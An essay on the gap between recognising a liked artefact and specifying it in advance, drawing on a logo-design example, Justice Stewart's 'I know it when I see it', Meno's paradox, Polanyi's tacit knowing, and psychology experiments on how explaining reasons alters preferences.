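# Recognising what you like in a generated artefact without being able to specify it in advance

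## What is the difference between recognising what you like and specifying it?

People who want something made for them often say that they cannot describe it but will know it when they see it. They say this to architects, tailors and programmers, and now to software that generates pictures or prose from a line of text. Whether they are right is largely a question for experiment, but it helps to first separate the several claims they are making.

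Suppose a baker hires a designer to draw a logo for her shop. She asks for something "warm but not old-fashioned", then turns down the first nine drafts. One is too cute, another looks like a bank's logo, and she can say only that the rest are wrong. The tenth shows a loaf drawn in a single uneven line, with the shop's name in small letters underneath. She accepts it within seconds. She had not mentioned any of these features at the first meeting, and she is fairly sure that she could not have.

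An *artefact* is a made thing that one person can show to another for judgement, such as a draft logo, a text, an interface or a program. *Recognition* is judging, with the artefact in view, whether you like it or which of several you prefer. The baker did this with each draft. She could not supply a *specification*, a description given before the artefact exists, from which someone else could produce it or select it. "Warm but not old-fashioned" was not enough, because a competent designer followed it faithfully and produced nine logos that she did not want.

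The baker's brief is still a partial specification, though. If logos differed in only ten respects, with two options for each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible logos. A brief that settled six of the ten would leave 2⁴ = 16. If the baker liked just one of those 16, a designer working through them in random order would need 8.5 drafts on average to reach it. So the baker could reject nine drafts even if the brief had already ruled out 1,008 of the 1,024 logos.

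*Elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what a person wants, by asking, showing or both. The designer asked at the first meeting and showed after that. He could also have shown the baker the drafts two at a time and asked which was better, which is a *pairwise comparison*. Ten drafts make 45 pairs. Her answers would have ranked the nine rejects, which her refusals did not do, but a comparison produces a winner even between two logos she would never put on her door. It also matters whether she sees the options or only hears them described. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a paper on how generative AI tools can learn a user's preferences, gives the example query "Would you prefer location A or X?", which offers two options in words. A baker who answers "a wheatsheaf" when the designer asks "loaf or wheatsheaf?" may still choose the loaf when she sees the drawings.

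Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 AI tools for making things and found that they frequently produce something first and have the user react to it. One of them, VIVID, generates four dialogues from a passage of a lecture video, and the instructor picks the one closest to their existing teaching aim. This suits cases where the answer is easier to recognise than to state, but it fails when none of the four is right, because the instructor has no way to supply a better one.

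### Saying beforehand, picking out, explaining afterwards

The baker might be able to say beforehand what she wants, pick it out when someone shows it to her, and explain afterwards why she picked it. These are three abilities, and a person can have any one of them without the other two.

So far in this example, the baker can only pick from the drafts. When the designer asks what was right about the tenth one, she shrugs and says it looks like her shop.

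Suppose instead that the shop belongs to her brother, who is colour-blind. He wants the logo in the dark green that their grandfather painted on the door. He knows the paint maker's code for it, and he dictates the typeface and the size of every letter. Anyone could produce the logo from his description. But if the designer shows him the green version beside a brown one, he cannot tell by looking which one he asked for, and if pressed to choose he would be guessing.

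People can also explain a choice without recognising or specifying what they like, which is probably familiar from long meetings. A third owner has no idea what she wants, sees no difference between the drafts that matters to her, and accepts the tenth. She says she picked it because it was late and she wanted to go home. This explanation is true, but it has nothing to do with liking the draft. She could also have said that the rounded letters suggest warmth, which would have sounded better and been false. How well someone explains a choice is therefore poor evidence that they had a preference.

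Most real clients have some mixture of the two. An hour after accepting the tenth draft, the baker might be able to explain that the others were too neat and that the wobble in the line makes the bread look handmade. Another designer could use that explanation as a specification for her paper bags, though it came too late to specify the logo.

"I could not have described it" is a claim about the time before the person had seen anything like the thing. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "articulability gap" for a version of this problem in market research, where consumers cannot articulate preferences for products they have never encountered. The baker was in the same position, having never encountered a loaf drawn in one line.

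A brief can leave something out in different ways, and Ram and colleagues have useful terms for three of them. The baker did not mention the exact spacing of the letters because she does not care about it, and any sensible spacing will do (*underconstrained*). She had always pictured the name in small letters but never got that across (*underexpressed*). She had no answer in mind about the loaf, but she did care, since she would have refused a cupcake, and she decided only when she had drawings in front of her (*indeterminate*). A designer who treats all three gaps alike will waste her time on the spacing and guess at the lettering when he could have asked. Ram and colleagues apply these terms to what a system's design assumes about its users, because a published description of the software cannot show what a user actually has in mind. An outsider could easily mistake one of the baker's gaps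 for another, too.

Some people who say they cannot describe what they want have presumably not tried for very long. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, says that people often know intuitively what they want and struggle to express it precisely, but also that reflecting on one's goals and preferences is hard mental work and that users often fall back on generic commands. A fair test of whether the baker can specify what she wants would have to give her an hour and some good questions, rather than rely on the first sentence that came into her head.

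### What Justice Stewart claimed to know

The phrase "I know it when I see it" comes from *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, a U.S. Supreme Court case decided in 1964. Ohio had convicted Nico Jacobellis of obscenity for showing Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*, almost entirely because of one love scene near the end. The Court reversed the conviction. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result, and wrote in a one-paragraph opinion that he read the Constitution as limiting criminal obscenity laws to "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the term and admitted that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so", but said that he could recognise it and that this film did not qualify.

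According to Middle Tennessee State University's online entry *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, Stewart later lamented that "I know it when I see it" might become his epitaph. The phrase is now also used in software design, where it describes customers who can judge a working screen but cannot say what should be on it.

Stewart, however, was sorting films into a category. He did not say whether he liked *The Lovers*, and it would not have mattered, because a judge can dislike a film and still rule that it is lawful. So the phrase covers two claims. One is that I can tell whether a thing belongs to a certain kind without being able to define the kind. The other is that I can tell whether I like a thing even if I couldn't have said beforehand what I would like. The baker makes the first sort of judgement when she says that a draft looks like a bank's logo, and the second when she turns it down.

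Stewart's judgement and the baker's differ in how someone else could show them to be wrong. Stewart's colleagues watched the same film and could argue with him about a shared standard. Justice Brennan's opinion applied the Court's existing definition of obscenity, which depends on whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work's dominant theme appeals to prurient interest. Brennan concluded that the film was not obscene, as Stewart had without a definition. Chief Justice Warren, dissenting, doubted that anybody could define hard-core pornography more clearly than obscenity. The baker is judging only what she likes, so nobody can overrule her by appealing to a shared standard. If the designer thinks that she does not really like the tenth logo, he will have to find evidence in her own behaviour.

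Even where a shared standard exists, recognition without specification burdens other people. Brennan described this burden nine years later in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), in a U.S. Supreme Court dissent that Stewart joined. Since 1967 the Court had been reversing convictions whenever at least five Justices, each applying his own test, found the material not obscene. Brennan counted at least 31 such cases. He wrote that they settled matters between the parties but offered "only the most obscure guidance" to legislators, other courts and anyone trying to stay within the law, because the Justices were "manifestly unable to describe" obscenity "in advance" in terms that drew a clear line. A bookseller could find out where the line was only by being prosecuted and waiting for the Justices to rule. The designer with nine rejected drafts is in much the same position, though with less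 at stake, because he cannot work out what to draw next even though every verdict so far has been clear.

### Liking a thing and remembering it

Recognising what you like is different from what psychologists call recognition memory, which is knowing that you have encountered something before. In the usual test, the experimenter presents a set of items, later mixes some of them with new ones, and asks the person whether each item is old or new. Every answer is right or wrong because the experimenter knows which items were presented.

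The baker accepted the tenth logo although she had never seen it before and had no list to check it against. The next morning, she would know at once that she had seen the fourth draft, and she would still dislike it. Recognising that she likes a logo is therefore different from remembering that she has seen it. From here on, "recognition" means a judgement of liking or preference unless it is followed by "memory".

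The ambiguity matters in interface design, which has a well-known principle called "recognition over recall". A menu that lists the available commands spares users from having to remember them. *DimSteer* (2026), a system that gives writers controls over the style of AI-written text, extends the principle to preferences. A writer may not know in advance that they want a message to be warmer or less deferential, but may recognise the preference when they see a control for it. This seems sensible as design advice, but it assumes more about what goes on in the writer's mind than the menu example does. Someone who finds "Print" in a menu already wanted to print. A writer who sees a control for deference may have wanted to sound less deferential all along, or may have started wanting it on reading the label, and the two could well feel the same to them. The word "recognise" favours the first reading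 because it suggests a match with something already stored, although *DimSteer* itself draws on research suggesting that people often form their preferences during the interaction.

### Four tests of a pick

A liking can go wrong in ways that other people can observe, even though there is no correct answer to check it against. Four tests are enough for most purposes.

The simplest test is to show the baker the same ten drafts next week and see whether she picks the same one. A repeated choice is stronger evidence of a preference when there are more options, because someone choosing at random would repeat a choice among ten one time in ten, and a choice between two half the time. She may also choose the tenth draft again only because she remembers choosing it, so a tester can wait longer or mix the question in with many similar ones. A different answer doesn't prove that the first reflected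 no real preference, because people's tastes change. But if her answer changes every week, it is hard to say what she recognised.

A pick should also stay the same when things unrelated to the artefact change, such as the order of the drafts, their position on the table, or whether the designer asks which one to keep or which ones to throw away. An owner who always takes the last draft would pass the first test if the order stayed the same, but would fail this one once somebody shuffled the pile. The baker saw her loaf after nine disappointments, and she might not have accepted it if it had come first. Deciding which changes are irrelevant takes some judgement. The size of the printout may seem irrelevant, but it matters for a logo that has to be legible on the side of a van.

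A separate question is whether the pick predicts later satisfaction. After a year of seeing the loaf on the door every morning, the baker may be glad of it or sick of it. If she is glad, that doesn't prove much by itself, since she never lived with the other nine and might have grown fond of any of them. Better evidence would come from many people, some given their first choice and others their runner-up. If both groups are equally content a year later, their judgement on the day did not predict lasting satisfaction.

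The last test, and the one that matters most to anybody deciding how to run a project, is whether the pick serves the person better than an artefact made from their advance description. A second designer would make a logo using only the best brief the baker could write, and someone would compare it with the one she picked. The baker couldn't settle this at a glance, because the test is meant to evaluate that kind of judgement. The comparison would have to rest on which logo customers remember, or which one she still uses in five years.

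Whether someone accepts a draft can also depend on how much effort a better one would take. *When to Ask a Question* describes a user who could write an email that matched their preferences perfectly, but who rationally accepts a slightly worse one from an AI model because it takes almost no effort. A client who accepts a tenth draft may be doing the same, in which case her acceptance shows that it was worth stopping there, not that she liked this logo best of all the ones she could have had. Showing someone drafts can also take more effort than letting them specify what they want. Ram and colleagues remark that system designers often treat recognition as a universal fallback, even for users whose intent is already well formed. The colour-blind brother with his paint code is such a user. He would need only one draft, and somebody else would have to check its colour for him.

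## How can anyone recognise what they could not describe?

The baker's account can sound impossible. If she had no idea what logo she wanted, it is hard to see how she knew that the tenth draft was it, and if she did know, she could have told the designer. Plato described a version of this problem in the *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC in which Socrates and a visitor to Athens called Meno try to define virtue. After several definitions fail, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and which of the things he doesn't know he will look for. If Socrates does find it, Meno asks, "how will you know that this is the thing you didn't know?"

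Socrates turns these questions into a dilemma:

1. Either you know what you are looking for or you don't.
2. If you know it, you have no need to look.
3. If you don't know it, you can't look, because you don't know what to look for.
4. So looking for anything is either unnecessary or impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that people sometimes find things has to reject one of them. The usual reply is that "know" changes its meaning during the argument. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Possibility of Inquiry*, a review of a book by Gail Fine, sets out her version of this reply. Fine thinks that Meno is right about anyone in a "cognitive blank". Someone with no information about where a friend lives, or about how to find out, can't search for the house and wouldn't recognise it if they walked past. But people who lack knowledge are rarely in a blank.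 3:16 AM's *All You Wanted to Know About Plato on Meno's Paradox*, an interview, mentions partial knowledge and true belief as in-between conditions, and either is enough to start a search. In the dialogue, a slave solves a geometry problem by starting from true beliefs, such as that a square has four equal sides. So if "not knowing" means being in a blank, the first premise leaves out most people, and if it means having anything short of full knowledge, the third premise is false.

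The reviewer finds it odd that such a simple distinction could settle a puzzle that occupied some of the greatest thinkers of antiquity, and argues that Meno seems to have drawn it already. The reply also explains how a search starts better than how it ends. The brief "warm but not old-fashioned" gave the designer something to aim for, but it also fitted many logos that the baker rejected, so she must have used something other than the brief to decide when to stop.

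That could have been a capacity to respond. Someone adjusting a shower can tell when the water is right by standing in it, though most people couldn't give the temperature in degrees. They turn the tap until they no longer want to, without comparing the water to a description. The baker may have done the same with her drafts. If so, she didn't need to know beforehand what would satisfy her. This answers Meno's last question better for likings than for virtue, because Socrates wants the right definition of virtue and could feel satisfied with a wrong one. It doesn't settle whether the baker found something she had wanted all along.

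Plato's answer was that learning is recollection, and scholars still disagree about what that involves. Socrates describes the slave as taking up the knowledge "himself from himself". Fine takes this to mean that the slave works the answer out for himself. The reviewer thinks the phrase implies that the knowledge was already in him in some sense. A similar disagreement arises over whether the baker already liked one-line loaves before Friday or came to like them when she saw one.

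### What Polanyi thought the paradox proved

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, drew the stronger conclusion from the *Meno* that people must know things they cannot tell. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension* that Rekveld reproduces in *more Meno*, Polanyi argues that if people could clearly state everything they know, nobody could know a problem or look for its solution, yet people do solve problems.

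This doesn't follow. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, argued that one can escape the paradox as Polanyi states it without appealing to tacit knowing. Simon (1976), in *The Meno Paradox*, agreed and identified the faulty premise as "if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem". Suppose someone asks for the whole number that gives 5,329 when multiplied by itself. You can say exactly what you are looking for, but you still have to find it. You might try 71 and 72 before you reach 73, which you can confirm with a single multiplication. Simon had earlier compared this to the difference between a blueprint, which lets you identify an object, and a recipe, which lets you make one, since having the first doesn't guarantee having the second.

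Simon's reply doesn't explain the baker, because she doesn't have the blueprint either. Polanyi's examples come closer, and they don't depend on the *Meno*. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) says that we can recognise a face we know among a million, yet usually cannot tell how we do it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) adds that almost any description of a person would fit millions of others. The British police of the time tried to solve this problem with a file of slides showing 550 facial characteristics, from which a witness picked the eyes, lips and chin closest to the ones they remembered. If the file had held 110 slides for each of five features, a witness could have assembled 110⁵ faces, or about 16 billion, without describing any of them. Even so, the composite picture was only one clue among others. Polanyi also reports that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs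 of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. When you look at a friend's face, you attend to the face, so your awareness of it is *focal*. Your awareness of the width of the mouth or the set of the eyes is only *subsidiary*, because you rely on these features to attend to the face. People may be unable to identify what they rely on, even though they can report what they attend to. Polanyi cites an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but couldn't say which syllables they were. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the result in 1956 but, according to Polanyi, accepted it in 1960.

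If this is right, the baker could have been responding to the wobble in the line while attending to the logo as a whole. But "cannot tell" may be too strong. Polanyi allows that someone who shifts attention to the details can make some of them explicit, and that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts that a skilled person performs but could never list. So a client who can't at first say what she is responding to may only need help attending to the details.

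Liking a logo also differs from knowing a friend's face. The friend had that face before you tried to describe it, and you can be right or wrong about which person you pick out. Polanyi's examples show that people can tell things apart more finely than they can describe them, but not that the baker's preference existed before she saw the drafts. Saying that she "knew more than she could tell" assumes that it did.

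### What a description leaves out, and what pointing leaves out

Part of the gap would remain however well the baker could express herself. Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge by acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing, from knowledge by description, which is knowing it only as whatever fits a certain phrase. (Russell wouldn't have counted seeing a sheet of paper as acquaintance with the paper, only with its apparent colour and shape, but the looser sense is enough here.) Until the baker sees the tenth draft on Friday, she knows it only by description, as "the drawing the designer is bringing". Suppose that on Thursday the designer had read her the coordinates of every point on the line. That list would have been a complete specification, since a printer could have produced the logo from it, but she still wouldn't have known whether she liked the logo.

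Pointing at something she likes isn't enough either, for reasons Ludwig Wittgenstein gave in his *Philosophical Investigations*. He was discussing ostensive definition, which means explaining a word by pointing at an example. If someone points at two nuts and says "that is called 'two'", the listener may think that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Wittgenstein says that every ostensive definition can be misunderstood, including those of names and colours. He also imagines one person pointing at a vase to show off its marvellous blue and another pointing at it for its shape. The first can say that they concentrated on the colour, but the two gestures might look the same. Topological Media Lab, in a commentary on these passages, finds this ambiguity in every imaginable case of pointing. Polanyi noticed it too, and wrote that the term "ostensive definition" conceals a gap which the listener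 has to bridge by an intelligent effort.

"I like this one" leaves the same gap. Suppose again that logos differ in ten respects, with two options for each, and that the baker likes any logo that has certain features, whatever the rest of it looks like. Her yes to the tenth draft shows only that those features are among its ten. They could be any combination of one or more of the ten, which makes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possibilities before the designer takes her refusals into account. If she also likes a second logo that shares six features with the tenth draft, the ones that matter must be among those six, which leaves 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possibilities. The designer could also show her the tenth draft with only the wobbly line changed to a neat one. If she turns that down, he knows that the wobble matters, though other features may matter too.

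The baker may be no better placed than the designer here. She knows she likes the logo, but she doesn't automatically know why. If she tells another designer to make the paper bags "like this", he might reasonably draw a croissant in one line or a loaf in five lines.

### Four explanations of one email

A freelance illustrator gets a message from a publisher who wants to meet her. She asks an AI program to write a short, friendly reply accepting. The draft thanks the publisher twice, offers to meet at any time that week, and has three exclamation marks. She reads it and thinks "too eager", a phrase she hadn't thought of when she typed the request. There are at least four explanations for why it occurred to her only when she read the draft.

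She may have had this preference for years but lacked the words for it. She has always disliked gushing emails and would have rejected this one on any day, but "friendly" was the closest word she could find. This explanation fits Polanyi best, because she would have been responding to the exclamation marks and the second thank-you without attending to them. If so, teaching her to describe tone should improve her requests without changing her choices.

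Alternatively, it never occurred to her that the program might offer the publisher her whole week, so she had no reason to forbid it. She needed to see the range of possible drafts. Vocabulary helps in this case only when it makes her aware of a possibility she hadn't considered, as a control labelled "deference" might.

She may also have known how keen she wanted to sound and been able to explain it, but found that too much work. She would have had to decide how many times to thank him and which afternoons to offer, and by then she would more or less have written the email. Simon observed that if no part of a structure can be inferred from any other part, the structure is its own simplest description, and a three-line email is close to that. Reading the draft, by contrast, took her ten seconds. People dispute whether judging is generally easier than producing, but this explanation only requires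 that it was easier for her with this email.

Or she may have had no view about how keen to sound until she saw a draft. This one would have looked gushing if she had just read a colleague's curt reply to a similar invitation, but after an even more effusive draft she might have found it restrained and sent it. Experimental evidence suggests that people form some of their preferences this way. If she did, teaching her words for tone could change what she chooses, because someone who has just learned to call emails "eager" may start to object to eagerness.

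Suppose she now has six drafts to choose from. The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Why she could not say it beforehand | If she chooses again a month later | If someone teaches her words for tone | If the drafts come in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lacked the words | Same draft | Better requests, same choice | Same choice |
| She did not know the options | Same draft, unless a new kind of draft has turned up | Better requests if the words reveal new options | Early favourites differ, but the choice is the same once she has seen all six |
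| Describing it was too much work | Same draft | Little change | Same choice if she sees all six together, but she may stop at the first adequate one if they come singly |
| She had no settled preference | Often a different draft, especially in different company | The choice itself may change | The choice may change even after she has seen all six |

The second column is the weakest test. A person with a stable preference can still pick the draft she likes less when the two are close. If the illustrator picks the one she prefers nine times out of ten, and each choice is independent of the last, she will give the same answer twice with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. So nearly one repeat in five would give a different answer without any change in what she likes. Matching answers can also mislead, because a preference she formed on reading the drafts in March may well have lasted until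 April.

Varying the order is more informative, provided that the tester compares different people. Suppose 200 illustrators each read the six drafts, half starting with the most effusive and half with the most curt, and then choose with all six side by side. Random slips should affect both halves equally. If the people who started with the effusive draft consistently choose warmer emails than the others, the order has helped to form their preference, which none of the other three explanations would account for. The illustrators need to see all six drafts together when they choose because, if they accepted or rejected them one at a time, the busy ones would take the first acceptable one, and their choices would depend on the order even if they all knew what they wanted.

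If the order makes no difference, three explanations are left, and the tester can separate them by seeing what improves the request. The tester could teach some of the illustrators words for tone, show others a range of unlabelled sample emails, and pay the rest just to spend an hour on the request. Someone would then write emails from the old and new requests, and the illustrators would choose between them without knowing which came from which. If only the hour helped, the original requests were poor because nobody had thought it worth writing better ones. The samples might give people preferences as well as information, so if requests improved after people saw them, the tester would have to check that the order of the samples didn't affect what people asked for.

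One person's reactions to different parts of the same email can have different explanations. The illustrator may always have disliked exclamation marks, may never have imagined that the draft would offer her whole week, and may have had no opinion about the second thank-you until she saw it beneath the first. Her complaint, "too eager", covers all three and says more than "I don't like this one". But if she sends it back to the program as an instruction, she could get a draft that replaces the exclamation marks with full stops and still offers her whole week.

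## Does putting reasons into words distort a preference?

The illustrator's complaint that the email was "too eager" may also be mistaken. Perhaps the draft put her off because it opened like a scam she had received that morning, and she blamed eagerness because it is a plausible fault in an email. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often make this kind of mistake. In their view, people have little or no direct access to the process that produced a liking or a decision. When people explain one, they infer a plausible cause, and they are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible.

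In one of their demonstrations, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

Another demonstration used a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Some of the 152 students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read it said it added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so those who had read it could have answered without observing their own reactions.

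Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they say they were bad at predicting which ones would work. They also admit that the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper on the stocking study, objects that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she looked along the row and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed just as good, without realising that this habit favours whatever is on the right.

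People can also do much better than the passers-by did. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants choose 100 times between two homes or two films, each presented as a table of nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. The participants then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. In two studies of homes, their answers correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights a statistical model inferred from their choices. In a study of films, the average correlation was 0.57. Other people who saw the same choices were worse at guessing the weights. But the table had already divided each option into named features. Someone tasting a jam has to pick out the features themselves, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of what influences them when the attributes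 are less explicit.

Timothy Wilson, who co-wrote the 1977 paper, later argued that a wrong explanation often changes the liking itself. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) give the example of people who like a Monet at once, because of features they couldn't list. When they try to say why, the easiest things to put into words may be that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. These sound like good reasons, so they lower their opinion of the painting to match. If they bought a picture that day, they would choose by the new opinion. A few weeks later, they would have stopped thinking about those reasons and gone back to their usual way of reacting to paintings, and they would regret the choice.

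Suppose a buyer's liking for a picture is a weighted average of two scores out of ten, normally with a weight of 0.7 for atmosphere and 0.3 for subject. A Monet scores 9 for atmosphere and 4 for subject, which makes 7.5 overall. A funny picture of a cat scores 4 and 8, which makes 5.2. Subject is easier to talk about than atmosphere, so while she is explaining her reasons, the weights shift to 0.2 for atmosphere and 0.8 for subject. The Monet now gets 5.0 and the cat picture 7.2, so she takes the cat picture home. When her usual weights return, she rates it at 5.2 again, lower than the 7.5 she would give the Monet.

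Putting reasons into words distorts a preference only if the reasons that come to mind conflict with the first reaction. Someone who loves a painting and wrongly believes it is because of the colours will still love it. Wilson and colleagues also think that people can explain their attitudes to a can opener fairly well, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and those are probably the real ones.

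### Jams, courses and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested the idea on 49 college students and five strawberry jams. *Consumer Reports* had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, according to JoVE, which publishes videos for teaching experiments. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Then everyone rated the jams.

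The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks discuss the results in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded*. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.55 for the students who hadn't explained their likings and 0.11 for those who had. (A correlation of 1 would mean the same order as the experts, and 0 would mean no relationship. A student who swapped the experts' first and third jams, and also their fourth and fifth, would score 0.5.)

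The second study looked at how 243 students chose college courses. Some listed their reasons, while others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion, which here meant earlier students' evaluations of the courses. Wilson and Schooler think that listing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, while rating everything made the courses look more alike. According to Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, rating every attribute did more harm than listing reasons. This is a reason to worry about starting a project with a long form that asks the client about colour, typeface and many other attributes separately.

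One objection to the earlier studies is that a student need not agree with the experts. If she prefers the jam they ranked 44th, she should buy that one. Wilson and colleagues raised this objection themselves and ran the poster experiment to answer it.

They recruited 43 women at the University of Virginia and showed each of them five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break", and had been much less popular in a pretest. Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, each woman learned that she could take one home. She chose alone from bins of rolled-up copies, and the researchers worked out which poster she had taken by counting those left.

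Of the 21 women who had written about their studies, 20 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. An experimenter who didn't know which group each woman had been in phoned them an average of 25 days after the session. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it now, and how much money they would want for it. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation on the combined measures.

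This answers the objection because each woman judged her own poster. If those who took the cat home had been just as pleased with their choice as the others were, there would be no grounds for saying they chose badly, even if an art critic disliked the poster. Ratings from the day itself would not have revealed the problem, since the women who gave reasons rated their chosen posters slightly higher than the others rated theirs. The researchers assigned the women to the two groups at random, so the difference is unlikely to have come from one group being harder to please.

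### How far to trust the results

The samples are small. If the women who gave reasons had chosen as the others did, about 21 of the 22 would have taken an art poster instead of 14, so the difference is only seven people. A single student's agreement with the experts also means very little, because with only five jams, a random ranking has a 27 in 120 chance of scoring 0.5 or more. Only the group averages are informative, and they concern one set of jams. The researchers also chose posters whose attractions differed in how easy they were to describe. If the most popular posters had been the easiest to praise, giving reasons might have done no harm.

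Newell and Shanks have a different objection to the jam study, which is that the students' ratings matched their reasons. Those who wrote that they liked a jam's fruitiness then rated it highly, so they knew the immediate basis of their ratings, even if experts would have used a different one. They may also have made their ratings fit their reasons because they expected someone to check. The same pattern appeared in the poster study, where the attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated at 0.93 with her ratings. But the experimenter had dropped her reasons in a bin before she rated anything, and nobody watched her choose. She might still have wanted to be consistent in her own eyes. In that case, explaining her reasons would have changed her choice through a wish for consistency rather than a mistake about what she liked, but both would have led her to the same poster.

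The timing may also matter. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they were partly explaining memories and could have confused one jam with another. Newell and Shanks point to a footnote about five early participants who gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but they acknowledge that five people can't settle the question. The poster study gives better evidence on whether memory explains the effect, because the women could look at all five posters while they wrote, and giving reasons still changed what they liked.

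The last step of Wilson's account, in which the old attitude returns, is an inference. Nobody measured what the women thought of the posters before they wrote their reasons, and the phone call covered only the poster each woman had taken. The account also implies that women who gave reasons but still took an art poster should have been as happy as the women who wrote about their studies, but they seem to have been less happy. Adjusted for how much they had liked the poster on the day, their satisfaction averaged −0.11, compared with 0.27 for women who took an art poster without giving reasons. The researchers also reached six women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster. Their average was −0.42, which fits the account better. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into these groups, which were small and self-selected by choice of poster. Still, giving reasons may have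 made some women like their posters slightly less, as well as leading people to choose the wrong ones.

Some people may also have had no settled attitude to return to, at least about jam. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) secretly replaced the jam or tea that people had chosen with a different one, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

Thorsteinson and Withrow tested the effect of giving reasons, using a different setting, and didn't find it. In their first experiment, 153 students read 15 facts about each of four flats, one fact at a time. One group then spent four minutes listing what they liked and disliked about the flats. The other three groups thought silently for four minutes, did an unrelated task, or rated the flats immediately. The four groups gave similar ratings, and overall the students preferred the flat with the most good features.

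Thorsteinson and Withrow suggest that listing reasons did no harm because the students had only read about the flats, whereas a visit might have left impressions that are hard to put into words. This fits Wilson's account, since the students would have had no wordless reaction for the reasons to displace. But Thorsteinson and Withrow offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the course study is a problem for it, because those students were also judging pieces of information about courses they hadn't yet taken. The flat experiment is better evidence that the effect has limits than that the jam and poster results were wrong. Thorsteinson and Withrow also describe an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999) in which people who analysed their reasons were worse at predicting the winners of college basketball games than people who relied on intuition. Those predictions could be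 checked without judging anyone's taste, but predicting a winner isn't the same as liking a poster.

### Does it help to know the subject?

In an earlier experiment by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989), which Wilson and colleagues summarise, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. Knowledgeable people tended to have consistent beliefs, so whichever ones came to mind supported the attitude they already had. People who knew less were more likely to think of a reason that contradicted their attitude.

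Wilson and colleagues looked for the same pattern with the posters by dividing the women according to how many art courses they had taken. Their average ratings, on a nine-point scale, were:

| Art background and type of poster | Wrote about their studies | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer courses, art posters | 7.39 | 5.56 |
| Fewer courses, humorous posters | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| More courses, art posters | 6.25 | 6.50 |
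| More courses, humorous posters | 4.17 | 4.97 |

Giving reasons reversed the order for the women who had taken fewer courses and hardly changed the art ratings of the others. Later satisfaction followed a similar pattern, falling a lot among the less experienced women and slightly among the rest. However, the researchers had course data for only 35 women, and the usual test for whether the effect differed between the two groups was not significant for ratings (p = 0.10) or satisfaction (p = 0.14). A more specific test, which compared the less experienced women who gave reasons with everyone else, did show a clear difference in satisfaction. Art background made no detectable difference to which poster people took. The poster study therefore gives some support to the idea that knowledge protects people, but it would be weak evidence without the politics experiment.

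If experts are less prone to this distortion, it isn't clear why. Newell and Shanks mention that expert tasters have a vocabulary for subtle distinctions, while Wilson's explanation is that experts have more consistent beliefs. The difference matters to a client preparing to meet a designer. If vocabulary protects experts, she could learn a list of typographic terms in an evening. But if the protection comes from consistent beliefs, those terms might make things worse by giving her new reasons that sound plausible but have nothing to do with her taste, and she would do better to spend the evening looking at logos.

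### From explaining a thing to specifying one

The students had tasted the jams before explaining their opinions of them, and the women had the posters in front of them, whereas a client who writes a brief is describing something that doesn't exist yet. The experiments therefore don't show that writing a specification changes what someone will like. They also don't measure how good the specification would be, because nobody made a poster from what the women wrote.

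The women who gave reasons listed about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, even though women who hadn't given reasons clearly preferred the paintings. A designer working from those reasons might well have produced another cat poster. The baker's brief could have the same bias if it included "warm" because warmth is easy to ask for and left out the uneven line because that is harder to ask for.

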